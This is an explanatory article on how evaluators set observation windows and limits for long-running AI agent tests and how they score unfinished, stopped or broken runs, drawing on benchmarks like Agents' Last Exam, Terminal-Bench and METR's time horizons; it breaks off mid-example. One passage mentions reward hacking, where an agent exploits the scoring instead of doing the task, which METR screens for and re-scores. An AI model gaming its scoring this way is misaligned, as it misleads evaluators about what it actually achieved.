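# Observation windows for long-running AI agent tasks: unfinished runs, early checks and late errors

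## What is an observation window, and what can a run look like when it closes?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads a task and chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. Companies and researchers now give agents tasks that last for hours and occasionally days. To measure how well an agent does them, an evaluator has to decide when to stop watching and record a score. The observation window is the whole period the evaluator watches. It covers the time the agent spends working and any time afterwards when the evaluator is still checking for consequences.

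The observation window hardly mattered in older tests of language models, because a model answered quickly and only its answer was marked. The score of an agent that works through an afternoon can depend partly on when the window closes. The agent may have nothing to show at two o'clock and a complete result by five. It may also report success at five with a fault in the work that nobody notices until the following week.

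### The parts of a test

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the start until the agent stops or something stops it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial".

The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, keeps the history of the work so far and enforces any limits. Any test of an agent tests the model and this harness together. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which starts the runs, records them and adds up the grades.

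Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built the Agents' Last Exam benchmark of professional computer work, describe the loop that most current harnesses share. The harness assembles the history and sends it to the model, which either calls a tool or delivers its work. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history, compresses the history if it has grown too long, and repeats the loop. Unless something stops the run earlier, it ends when the model delivers its work, so the agent decides when it has finished and can be wrong.

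A grader marks the result and can be a program, another model or a person. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with a message saying it has booked the flight. A good grader ignores the message and checks the airline's database for a reservation.

A limit, finally, is an amount of something after which the harness stops the run from outside. Evaluators set limits in four currencies:

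- wall-clock time, meaning time as an ordinary clock shows it: Sun and colleagues allow each run five hours;
- tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write;
- steps, or turns: in Anthropic's sample test of a customer-service agent the grader accepts at most ten, so the cap sits in the marking rule and not in the harness;
- money: for one test, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports, the evaluation nonprofit METR let each run spend up to $10,000 on computing and operating costs.

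These measures do not convert into one another at a steady rate. Wall-clock time includes the time the model spends writing, the wait for the provider's server and the time that tools take, and a tool call may mean compiling a large program or training a small model. In the results of Sun and colleagues, Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.7, used about 496 million tokens and 55 hours across the benchmark's public tasks. With Opus 4.8 it used slightly fewer tokens, about 469 million, but took 466 hours, more than eight times as long. Sun and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in time-outs, retries and how much work a harness does in parallel.

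Server delay can also change from hour to hour. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates on its tests vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic reports this only anecdotally and has not measured the effect. If the effect is real, an agent gets less done within a five-hour limit when the servers are busy.

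### How long runs have become

A run on Agents' Last Exam takes tens of minutes to hours and costs $3 to $10 on average. An Anthropic engineering post describes a harness that wrote whole applications in sessions of several hours, using one agent to plan, one to build and one to evaluate.

The figure people quote most often for the length of agents' work is METR's "time horizon", which is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long agents run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it for each model it tests. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and times them. It then has the agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needed. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early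 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

Sixteen hours is therefore the time a person would need for the task, and METR says that the horizon is not how long agents can work on their own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up. An evaluator cannot use the horizon to set a sensible time limit for a run.

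The critic Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure stands for success only half the time, and only on software tasks. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, and that beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

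In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

The best-documented case of a job that occupied agents for days is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, Bun's creator had Claude translate the code, more than half a million lines, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes about 50 workflows that ran continuously over 11 days, each a loop in which some copies of the model wrote code and others reviewed and corrected it. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable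 5* reports that the job used about 64 copies and cost roughly $165,000.

The 11-day port was a long job made up of many shorter runs supervised by a person, rather than one agent working alone. For most of that time Sumner watched the workflows, read their output and had Claude rewrite the loops when something went wrong. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own model.

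### Three clocks

People often speak of "the time limit" of an evaluation when three different clocks are running.

The run limit is measured from the start of each run. Under a five-hour limit, a run that begins at noon must end by 5 p.m., and one that begins at 3 p.m. must end by 8 p.m.

The evaluator decides when to compare the agents' results, whatever stage the individual runs have reached. A batch can take much more calendar time than the limit on a single run suggests. METR launches six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all, which in theory need only about a day. But machines break, tasks need repair and runs start over, so the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator who tallied such a batch on the second day would be mixing runs that had ended with others that had restarted that morning.

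A separate follow-up clock starts when the agent declares the task done. Until it runs out, the evaluator keeps checking the work for mistakes, since some don't show at first.

The Bun port shows the difference between the last two. Early on 6 May, the first version of the code was written, but it had about 16,000 compiler errors and nothing worked. When the full automated tests first ran, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. On 14 May, the tests passed on all six platforms that Bun supports. Someone inspecting the port would have reached a different verdict on each of those dates.

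Follow-up began after that. Anthropic included the new version in a 17 June release of Claude Code, and on 8 July Sumner wrote that hardly anyone had noticed the change. Willison (2026), an independent developer, searched his own copy of the program and found signs of the new Bun. In the 55 days between the passing tests and Sumner's report, ordinary use could have exposed faults that the tests had missed.

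### The state of a run at closing time

When the window closes, each run is in one of five states:

- It has passed: the agent ended the run and the grader accepted the result.
- It has ended with a wrong result: the agent ended the run and the grader rejected what it delivered.
- A limit has stopped it.
- It is still going.
- An infrastructure fault has broken it.

A run can end early with a wrong result. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and found that in 17% of those they could classify, the agent had stopped early or not produced what the task required. More time would not have changed these results, because the agent had already chosen to end the run.

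The five-hour limit in the same benchmark stopped 3.8% of runs. From the outside, a stopped run looks like one that is still going, because the agent has not yet delivered in either case, and both count as unfinished. An evaluator can wait for a run that is still going, but a stopped run can continue only if the harness saved its state and can resume it.

Infrastructure faults are harder to classify. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, in containers, which are sealed-off environments that each get a share of a machine's memory and processors. In the strictest set-up, the cluster killed a container as soon as it exceeded its share, and 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the allowance and to 0.5% with no ceiling. A memory ceiling is in a sense a limit too, but the strict set-up killed containers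 for momentary spikes that had little to do with whether the agent could do the task. Whoever writes the harness decides whether a killed container is recorded as a fault, a limit or a plain failure.

A score alone isn't enough to determine what state a run was in when the window closed. Agents' Last Exam gives a zero whenever the output is missing, including when a run times out or refuses the task, so a zero in its results can mean a wrong answer or no answer yet. A pass is also provisional. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and people then review the suspicious runs and re-score them where necessary. An evaluator who wants to know later what happened has to store each run's state and elapsed time with its score.

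Statisticians call unfinished runs right-censored. Their results exist, or would exist if the runs continued, but fall after the end of observation. "Right" refers to a time axis drawn from left to right, where the unobserved part is to the right of the point where observation stopped.

Let *T* be the time a run needs to reach its own end and *C* the time the evaluator watches it. If *T* is no greater than *C*, the evaluator sees both the ending and the result. Otherwise, the evaluator knows only that *T* is greater than *C*. This is still partial information, because a run that reached the five-hour limit had certainly not delivered in five hours, whereas a run whose records somebody deleted gives no information.

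### Two agents, 100 runs each

In the following invented example, agents A and B each make 100 runs, all starting at the same moment. No infrastructure breaks, and the grader makes no mistakes.

| Agent | Time since start | Passed | Ended with a wrong result | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| A | 4 hours | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A | 12 hours | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 2 hours | 20 | 5 | 75 |
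| B | 4 hours | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| B | 12 hours | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Agent A finishes all its runs by the fourth hour. Agent B takes up to three times as long but ends with 20 more passes than A. A has twice as many passes as B at two hours and still leads by five at four hours.

Two situations can produce the same counts in B's row at four hours. If the evaluator set a four-hour limit, the harness has stopped 45 of B's runs and their results will never arrive. If the limit was twelve hours and somebody checked the results after four, those 45 runs are still going, and the evaluator can get their results by waiting; 25 will pass and 20 will fail.

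All the runs start together, which keeps the example simple because each run's age equals the time since the batch began. If half of B's runs had started two hours late, they would have been only two hours old at a fourth-hour inspection, and fewer of them would have been complete. The table also has no follow-up period, so B's 70 passes reflect the grader's verdict at the moment each agent declared itself done.

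## Why is an unfinished run not a failed run?

Four hours into the example, 45 of agent B's 100 runs have no result. On many tasks a run passes nothing until the work is almost complete, so a run that is about to succeed can look the same as one that never will. An evaluator who needs a number that afternoon and records all 45 as failures may be wrong about some of them.

Suppose an agent has translated nine tenths of a program's files from one language into another. The translated files still depend on functions in the remaining ones, so the program doesn't compile and no tests can run. The score is zero, the same as when the agent had translated one file. The port of Bun was in this state eight days before it passed its tests. In *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents with a 20-minute limit, a time-out can turn a nearly complete set of changes into a failure.

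Some graders deliberately keep the score at zero until a run meets a basic requirement. Sun and colleagues describe this scheme, a gate followed by a score, as the most common one in Agents' Last Exam. In one task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool through a block of material, and the grader simulates the cut. Any collision makes the score zero, however close the finished shape is to the right one. If there are no collisions, 70% of the score depends on how much of the surface lies within 0.3 mm of the reference shape, and 30% on how much lies within 2 mm. The gate stops agents from earning marks for work that looks right but would wreck the machine. It also gives a run with one bad movement left to fix the same score as a run that has produced nothing.

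### Two different success rates

Whether an unfinished run should count as a failure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The term "success rate" is used for two different quantities. As before, let *T* be the time a run needs to reach its own end, and let *t* be a deadline.

- Success within *t* is the probability that a run ends by itself no later than *t* and passes, or P(pass and *T* ≤ *t*).
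- Eventual success is the probability that a run passes if nobody ever stops it, or P(pass). A run that would go round in circles for ever never passes, so it lowers this rate.

Success within *t* never falls as *t* grows, and it never exceeds eventual success. Agent B succeeds in 20% of runs within two hours, 45% within four and 70% within twelve. All of B's runs have ended by then, so its eventual success is also 70%. Agent A reaches its eventual success rate of 50% within four hours.

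The right quantity to measure depends on what the reader needs to know. Success within a few hours matters to someone who needs the work by lunchtime, while eventual success matters to someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a kind of work at all. Readers can draw the wrong conclusion if an evaluator measures one and they take it for the other.

### Three ways to score the runs that have not ended

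Evaluators deal with unfinished runs in three ways: they count them as failures, leave them out, or grade whatever the agent has left behind.

After two hours, B has 20 passes, 5 wrong results and 75 unfinished runs. If the evaluator counts the unfinished runs as failures, B's success rate is 20%. That is correct for success within two hours but far too low as an estimate of eventual success. Any error from counting this way is an underestimate, because unfinished runs may still pass and recorded passes won't change.

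If the evaluator leaves out the 75 unfinished runs, B's finished-only rate is 20 passes out of 25, or 80%. This is ten points above its eventual rate, and it doesn't measure B's success within any time limit. It is also based on only a quarter of the runs.

Grading whatever an unfinished run has saved makes the result depend on when the agent saves its work. Suppose that 10 of the 75 unfinished runs have already saved a version that passes, and the agent is still polishing it. The evaluator would then record 30 passes. An agent that saves its output only at the end would get no extra passes this way, even if it were just as close to finishing. A version that passes at two hours may also fail by the end of the run, because the agent can still break it.

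An evaluator can report a range for B's eventual pass rate without assuming anything about the agent. B ends with 20 passes if all 75 unfinished runs fail and 95 if they all succeed, so its eventual rate on these 100 runs is between 20% and 95%. The range is 75 percentage points wide because 75% of the runs are unfinished.

| Agent | Time of check | Unfinished count as failures | Finished only | Range with no assumptions | Eventual rate |
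|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 40% | 57% | 40% to 70% | 50% |
| A | 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 2 hours | 20% | 80% | 20% to 95% | 70% |
| B | 4 hours | 45% | 82% | 45% to 90% | 70% |

Which agent looks better at two hours depends on how unfinished runs are counted. A leads by 20 points if they count as failures, and B leads by 23 if they are left out. The ranges for eventual success overlap, so these data alone are not enough to rank the two agents. The same is true at four hours, when A's result is final but B's could still end up above or below it. An estimate that uses the running times can narrow the range, but it requires an assumption about the runs that are still going.

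Another 100 runs of the same agent would give somewhat different counts by chance, and the ranges do not include this additional uncertainty.

### Which way the finished-only rate errs

In the example, the finished-only rate is too high for both agents at two hours. This won't always happen, because it depends on whether failures take longer than successes.

Suppose that a share *p* of all runs will eventually pass. By the time of the check, a share *a* of these future passes has ended, and a share *b* of the future failures. Then

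finished-only rate = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This is greater than *p* when *a* is greater than *b*, equal to *p* when they are equal, and smaller when *a* is smaller. For B at two hours, 20 of the 70 runs that will eventually pass have ended (29%), but only 5 of the 30 that will eventually fail (17%). Passes are ending sooner, so they are over-represented among the finished runs, and the pass rate among them is 80%.

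Suppose instead that B's failures tend to finish first. B still ends with 70 passes and 30 failures, but at two hours it has 5 passes and 20 wrong results. The same number of runs have finished as before, and the finished-only rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%, even though the agent's eventual success rate is still 70%.

An agent may fail quickly because it gives up early or wrongly believes it is done, or it may get stuck and keep trying for a long time, possibly without ever stopping. The same agent can do both on different tasks, so an evaluator can't know the direction of the error in advance. The group of runs that drops out can also be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that more than half of the failed trials in Terminal-Bench ended in a time-out, with the share ranging from 18% to 68% between harnesses.

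Some evaluators discard timed-out runs and try again. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of 23 agent configurations on 77 everyday digital tasks, excludes any attempt interrupted by a time-out or technical fault and retries until one finishes without interruption. Every task then has a result, but the retries don't remove the bias. If agent B had a two-hour limit and the evaluator retried every stopped run, only one attempt in four would finish, and 80% of those would pass. The published pass rate would be about 80%, and readers would not see that each counted run had taken four attempts on average.

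### How much a longer limit could add

A longer time limit can raise the pass rate by at most the share of runs that the current limit stopped, because runs that ended by themselves keep their results. With a four-hour limit, 45 of B's 100 runs pass and 45 are stopped, so a longer limit could raise its pass rate to at most 90%. In fact, 25 of the 45 stopped runs would pass with more time.

The check works best when few runs reach the limit. In Agents' Last Exam, 3.8% of runs did, so letting them all continue could raise the overall pass rate by at most 3.8 percentage points. Most of the failures in that benchmark came from agents that stopped on their own.

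The argument assumes, however, that the agent would have worked the same way under a longer limit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, and 91% of trials ended with the agent's own final submission. In tests with different limits, Claude models stopped after about the same share of the time allowed, and did better when the limit was longer. More time could therefore have affected more than the other 9% of trials, because an agent that paces itself this way can benefit from a longer limit even if it never runs out of time.

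So the bound holds if the evaluator lets stopped runs continue. It doesn't apply to new runs whose agents know from the start that they have more time. For the same reason, results at the four-hour mark of runs with a twelve-hour limit may differ from the results of runs with a four-hour limit.

### What benchmarks do with runs that reach the limit

In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) count unfinished runs as failures. Their benchmark tests whether a personal assistant does better on later tasks because it remembers earlier ones. A run scores zero if it times out or crashes, and they do not repeat it. The time limit is 300 seconds for most harnesses.

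A zero for an episode that reaches the 300-second limit partly reflects server speed. With the harness Hermes, episodes averaged 27 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6 and 258 seconds with Kimi K2.6, and Xue and colleagues attribute Kimi's long times to a slow connection to the model. Because Kimi's average was so close to the limit, some of its episodes probably reached it, and the resulting zeros would lower its score for a reason that has little to do with memory.

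Other evaluators distinguish delays caused by the agent from delays caused by anything else. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, a time-out counts as the agent's failure, but the evaluators don't score a run that the infrastructure interrupts, and they replace it with another run or a continuation. Eight agents produced 768 scored runs. The evaluators set aside another 215 runs that ended because the model's provider kept returning errors, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled and 18 that ended in infrastructure errors. Scoring those 341 runs as zero would have heavily distorted the results. The evaluators chose which runs to score by completion time and status, without looking at the scores, so they could not favour replacements that happened to score well. *SpecPath* makes the same distinction and reports the number of runs lost to technical faults.

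Leaving out broken runs is much safer than leaving out slow ones, because a server failure usually has nothing to do with the quality of the agent's work. It still tends to bias the sample toward short runs, because a ten-hour run is exposed to server failures for longer than a ten-minute run.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) combines two of the rules. Its agents build prediction models for four data-science competitions, under time limits of 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. If an agent overruns by more than a small grace period, the harness marks the run as a timeout even if a submission file exists, so finished work may go ungraded. The performance score is the median of the earliest five successful runs, so a timeout doesn't lower it. A timeout does lower the success rate, which Pinchuk reports separately.

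Readers of his leaderboard need both numbers, because an agent that produces an excellent model in half its runs and times out in the rest could have a better median than one that delivers a good model every time. The main tables also include only models with five successful runs in all twelve combinations of competition and time budget, so a model that could rarely finish in 240 seconds would be missing from them rather than listed with a low score.

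When few runs are unfinished, it matters little whether they are counted as failures or left out. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools, measured how far the quality of the agents' work fell on a ten-point scale, and applied both rules to the results. When runs that timed out or crashed were scored as zero, the average score for completing the task fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Among runs that finished both with and without the faults, it fell by 57%. The two figures are close because between 88% and 97% of runs in each group finished despite the faults. Reporting both takes one extra line and shows the reader whether the choice of rule affects the conclusion.

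*AgentTime* (2026) reports that PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce research papers, grades the work an unfinished run has produced. Agents' Last Exam also does this, and it has the most detailed published figures on its stopped runs.

### The stopped runs of Agents' Last Exam

At the five-hour cap, the usual grader marks whatever files are in the output folder. The stopped runs had a mean score of 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for runs that ended earlier. Sun and colleagues split the figures by the benchmark's three levels of difficulty:

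| Level | Mean score of other runs | Mean score of stopped runs | Gap in points | Share of runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum (middle) | 25.9 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 6.4% |

The figures don't show that the stopped runs were bad ones that would have failed anyway. The 33.2 is an average of final results, while the 20.7 is an average of work in progress. A run stopped at five hours with a score of 20 might have reached 80 by the sixth hour or stayed at 20, and the table would show 20 in either case. The collision check described above makes the score of a stopped run even less informative, because a run scores zero until it passes the check.

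The two groups also had different mixes of tasks. Runs on the hardest tasks reached the cap about twice as often as the others, and those tasks have low scores whether or not the run is stopped. Within each difficulty level, the gap shrinks to between 5.7 and 9.4 points, so the mix of tasks accounts for at least 3 of the overall 12.5 points. Comparing runs on the same task would probably shrink the gap further, because tasks within a level differ too.

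The scores of stopped runs also varied by harness. With OpenAI's Codex, stopped runs averaged 35.1 and other runs 36.8. With Claude Code, the averages were 22.0 and 40.1. With five harnesses, including Terminus, stopped runs averaged 0.0. Perhaps Codex tends to save a usable version early and improve it, while agents in some other harnesses write their files at the end. The averages can't confirm this, and some of them must rest on very few runs, since only 0.3% of OpenHands runs reached the cap. But if the explanation is right, grading the files at five hours measures how an agent saves its work as well as its ability to do the task.

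Even if every stopped run had gone on to score 100, the benchmark's mean score over all runs would have risen only from about 32.7 to 35.7. The rule for scoring stopped runs matters more for individual harnesses. OpenClaw had 5.7% of its runs stopped and Droid had 0.6%, so a close comparison between the two could depend on that rule.

To find out what the stopped runs would have scored, researchers would have to resume them from a saved state, or at least repeat the same tasks with a longer cap. Sun and colleagues include these runs in the scores but exclude time-outs from their breakdown of why agents fail, arguing that a time-out reflects the constraints of the environment and not the agent's reasoning. Excluding them is the more careful choice if the question is what agents are able to do.

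### When the deadline belongs to the task

All this assumes that the reader cares about eventual success, but often the reader needs the result by a deadline. An agent that has to prepare figures for a nine o'clock meeting has failed if they arrive at ten, and an evaluator who gave it credit for them would mislead anyone considering using the agent.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes a competition with a deadline of this kind. Each entrant submits a coding agent, which has 12 hours to work through a list of hidden tasks one after another. A slow agent doesn't reach the end of the list, so extra minutes on an early task can leave no time for a later one that it might have solved easily. Loading the largest model also uses more than five minutes of the 12 hours. Because speed is part of the skill being tested, Nguyen counts a run that a limit ends as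 not solved, and measured how fast the models write before designing any agent. At about 35 tokens a second, an agent with eight minutes per task can write at most 17,000 tokens, and fewer if it spends some of that time running tools.

Pinchuk defends his short budgets on similar grounds. He argues that producing a decent model quickly and improving one over many rounds are different capabilities, and that a strict budget makes the difference visible. That is a good reason to report results at several time limits. However, comparing his own three budgets doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit, because each came with different instructions to the agent.

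Scoring a late run as a failure is justified only if the time limit in the test resembles the deadline in the real job. Every real job has some deadline, so a success that comes too late may be of no practical use. But many test limits exist because computing time costs money and the evaluator has to stop somewhere. The projects behind Agents' Last Exam took professionals days or weeks, and a client who used to wait a week would hardly care whether an agent took five hours or six.

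PAST-Bench illustrates when an unfinished run should count as a failure. Five minutes could be a real deadline for a personal assistant, whose user is waiting for an answer. But one of the harnesses, Agent-Zero, divides its work among several sub-agents, and many of its runs passed five minutes without completing a single task. If that deadline had been part of the task, those runs would have shown that Agent-Zero was too slow, a result worth publishing. Xue and colleagues wanted to know how well it used its memory, so they gave it 20 minutes.

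## How much do limits change scores and rankings?

An evaluator can measure the effect of a limit by rerunning the agents with more time, or by recounting runs that had plenty of time as if the harness had stopped them earlier. Recounting needs no new runs, but it can only show the effect of a shorter limit. With either method, the model, the tasks and the grader have to stay the same.

### Giving Terminal-Bench agents up to 32 times as long

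In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and then tested how agents do on the new version, 2.1, when they have more time. Each task has its own time limit, which its contributor originally based on the resources they had used themselves. Under these standard limits, time-outs made up 68% of failures with Claude Code, the highest share, and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, the lowest.

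These figures compare different models as well as different harnesses. Claude Code ran two Claude models and GLM 5.1, while Gemini CLI ran two Google models. The percentages are also shares of failures, so the same percentage can stand for very different numbers of trials. For example, if 68% of failures are time-outs, an agent that passes 80 of 100 trials has about 14 time-outs, while one that passes 20 has about 54. In the actual results, time-outs outnumbered wrong answers for the weakest agents, such as the small model Qwen 3.5 9B in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2.

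Terminal-Bench tests whatever state the agent has left behind when it times out, so a timed-out trial can still pass. Of the timed-out trials it graded, 11.8% passed. In those trials, the agent had done the work but had not yet stopped, so a longer limit could not have improved the result.

Buchanan and colleagues then raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original, so a 15-minute limit would become eight hours. Agents could still stop as soon as they finished. Because the long trials were expensive, the researchers ran them with only some of the agents.

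The extra time made the most difference to a comparison between two harnesses running the same OpenAI models. Under the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's harness Codex than with Terminus-2, a gap as large as some gaps between models. Under the longest limits, that gap closed. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

Codex's lead therefore came mostly from GPT 5.4 solving problems sooner there, not from its being able to solve many more of them. Someone who read only the standard scores could easily miss this. Codex is still the better choice for anyone who needs the work within the standard limit.

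Most of the hard tasks remained unsolved under longer limits. At 32 times the standard limit, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen models, but agents still failed some tasks. Buchanan and colleagues measured coverage, the estimated chance that at least one of several trials at a task succeeds. As the budget grew, coverage rose and then levelled off below 100%, with the lowest plateaus for the smaller open models. Many agents that timed out under the standard limit would therefore have failed even with more time, so the number of time-outs overstates how many successes the limit prevents.

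Repairs to the benchmark, as well as the budget, affected the order of the agents. GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the repaired benchmark than on the old one and overtook GPT 5.4, whose coverage barely changed. Some of these repairs changed limits. For the task "crack-7z-hash", the maintainers changed only the time and memory allowances, and the pass rate across agents rose from 75.0% to 86.7%.

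The time-out shares of 18% and 68% describe only trials that ran normally. About 27% of the original trials had broken down for infrastructure reasons, and the researchers removed them before working out how the rest had failed. Long trials are more exposed to such breakdowns, so the removed ones may have included many that would otherwise have timed out. If so, the true shares would be higher.

### How scores grow with the token budget

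Researchers at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, varied tokens instead of time. They plotted the cumulative success rate on a set of narrow cybersecurity exercises against the number of tokens the agents had used. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The newest models did even better with more than 100 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 5 million tokens would have recorded all of these late successes as failures.

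Larger token budgets also helped outside cybersecurity. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, these tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, and a larger budget also improved results on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam by around 22%.

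AISI found that success in its cyber tests rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens).

Each doubling of the budget then adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. If *b* were 3, going from 1 million to 8 million tokens would add 9 points, because it takes three doublings. Adding another 9 points would mean raising the budget to 64 million tokens. The rule can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. AISI also warns that its samples are too small to give precise success rates, so more data could move the curves and the points where they level off.

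While the rule holds, there is no natural place to set the limit. Any practical limit misses some successes, and each additional success takes a larger increase in budget to find. Two agents with different values of *a* and *b* can also swap ranks as the budget grows. An agent that starts lower but gains more from each doubling will eventually overtake the other, unless its own curve levels off first.

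AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens for its own time-horizon estimates. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it does this to keep results comparable, and without the cap success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a horizon at all. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, which run to 12 hours. A low limit can keep an ageing test useful for comparing models, but the results still describe what a model can do with 2.5 million tokens, and the same model may do more with 50 million.

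### When the limit is already generous

In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose overall time limit, 9,300 seconds (2 hours and 35 minutes), was far longer than most of their attempts. They combined three open models with three harnesses, OpenClaw, OpenCode and ZeroClaw, and gave the agents questions whose answers a program can check, many of them from competition mathematics and advanced science. As a baseline, each model also answered in a single response without tools.

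The comparison of running times includes only attempts that existed for all four systems (the three harnesses and the direct baseline). This left 6,848 attempts per system, including failures and time-outs. The times below are averages over nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| System | Mean time | Median time | Time by which 90% of attempts had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 11.4 min | 7.2 min | 18.7 min |
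| OpenClaw | 9.6 min | 4.4 min | 27.3 min |
| OpenCode | 8.8 min | 3.6 min | 24.2 min |
| ZeroClaw | 8.6 min | 4.3 min | 19.8 min |

The cap was between 22 and 43 times the median. Zhou and colleagues then rescored the same attempts under 17 shorter caps, counting a correct answer as a failure if it came after the new cap. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, benchmark and system, at least one shorter cap kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. The exception was OpenCode running Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Correct answers there were still arriving close to the end, so even 9,300 seconds may have been too short.

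In eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, several caps preserved at least 99% of every system's accuracy, and the four systems also ranked in the same order at all of them. Such small losses make the stable order much less surprising. A system that scores 70%, for example, can't fall below 69.3%, so a rival that started more than 0.7 points behind could not have overtaken it. Zhou and colleagues show that an evaluator can safely trim a generous limit, but not that rankings stay the same under a limit short enough to lower an agent's score by several points.

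The table is some evidence that the order could change under tighter limits. On average, a cap of four minutes would stop more than half of the direct answers but fewer than half of OpenCode's attempts. A cap of 20 minutes would instead stop a larger share of OpenClaw's and OpenCode's attempts than of the direct baseline's. How much either cap would change the scores depends on how many of the stopped attempts would have been correct.

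For some agents, a limit would stop very few attempts that would have succeeded. When OpenClaw ran Qwen on GPQA-Diamond, its wrong attempts used 11.9 times as many output tokens on average as its correct ones. When it ran Gemma on another set of hard questions, the 10% of attempts that used the most tokens produced 62% of its output and no correct answers. Stopping those attempts would have saved most of the output without lowering accuracy. But an evaluator can identify them only afterwards, and Zhou and colleagues point out that token totals don't show when a failure becomes predictable. ZeroClaw's wrong attempts on GPQA-Diamond were barely longer than its correct ones, so length would have been a poor way to identify its failures.

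Rankings can also depend on whether the limit is in tokens or minutes. On a set of 30 competition problems, OpenCode with Qwen used 24.6% fewer output tokens than the direct baseline but took 49.6% longer. A tight token limit would therefore favour OpenCode, while a tight time limit would favour the direct baseline. Server load varied between runs, which may explain part of the time difference.

### Why rescoring works in one direction only

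Zhou and colleagues could shorten the limit afterwards because they knew when each attempt had ended. Suppose that an evaluator has made *n* runs with a limit *L*. For any shorter limit *c*,

success within *c* = (number of runs that passed and had ended by *c*) / *n*.

For a limit longer than *L* there is nothing to count, because no record exists of what the stopped agents would have done next. Agents A and B from the earlier example show the difference:

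| Runs used | Score at 2 hours | Score at 4 hours | Score at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, made with a 12-hour limit | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| B, made with a 12-hour limit | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| B, made with a 4-hour limit | 20% | 45% | anywhere from 45% to 90% |

One set of twelve-hour runs is enough to find the ranking at all three limits. An evaluator who had set the limit at four hours would have found A ahead but could not have checked whether its lead would last.

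The recount must also grade stopped runs as they would be graded under a real limit. Terminal-Bench grades whatever a stopped agent has left, so rescoring one of its trials at a shorter limit requires a copy of the files as they were at that limit. Without such copies, the evaluator can only count every run that went past the limit as a failure, and would miss any that would have passed, as 11.8% of time-outs did.

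Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) had to use this kind of rescoring in *FrontierMath Erdős* to correct a budget mistake. Their benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours.

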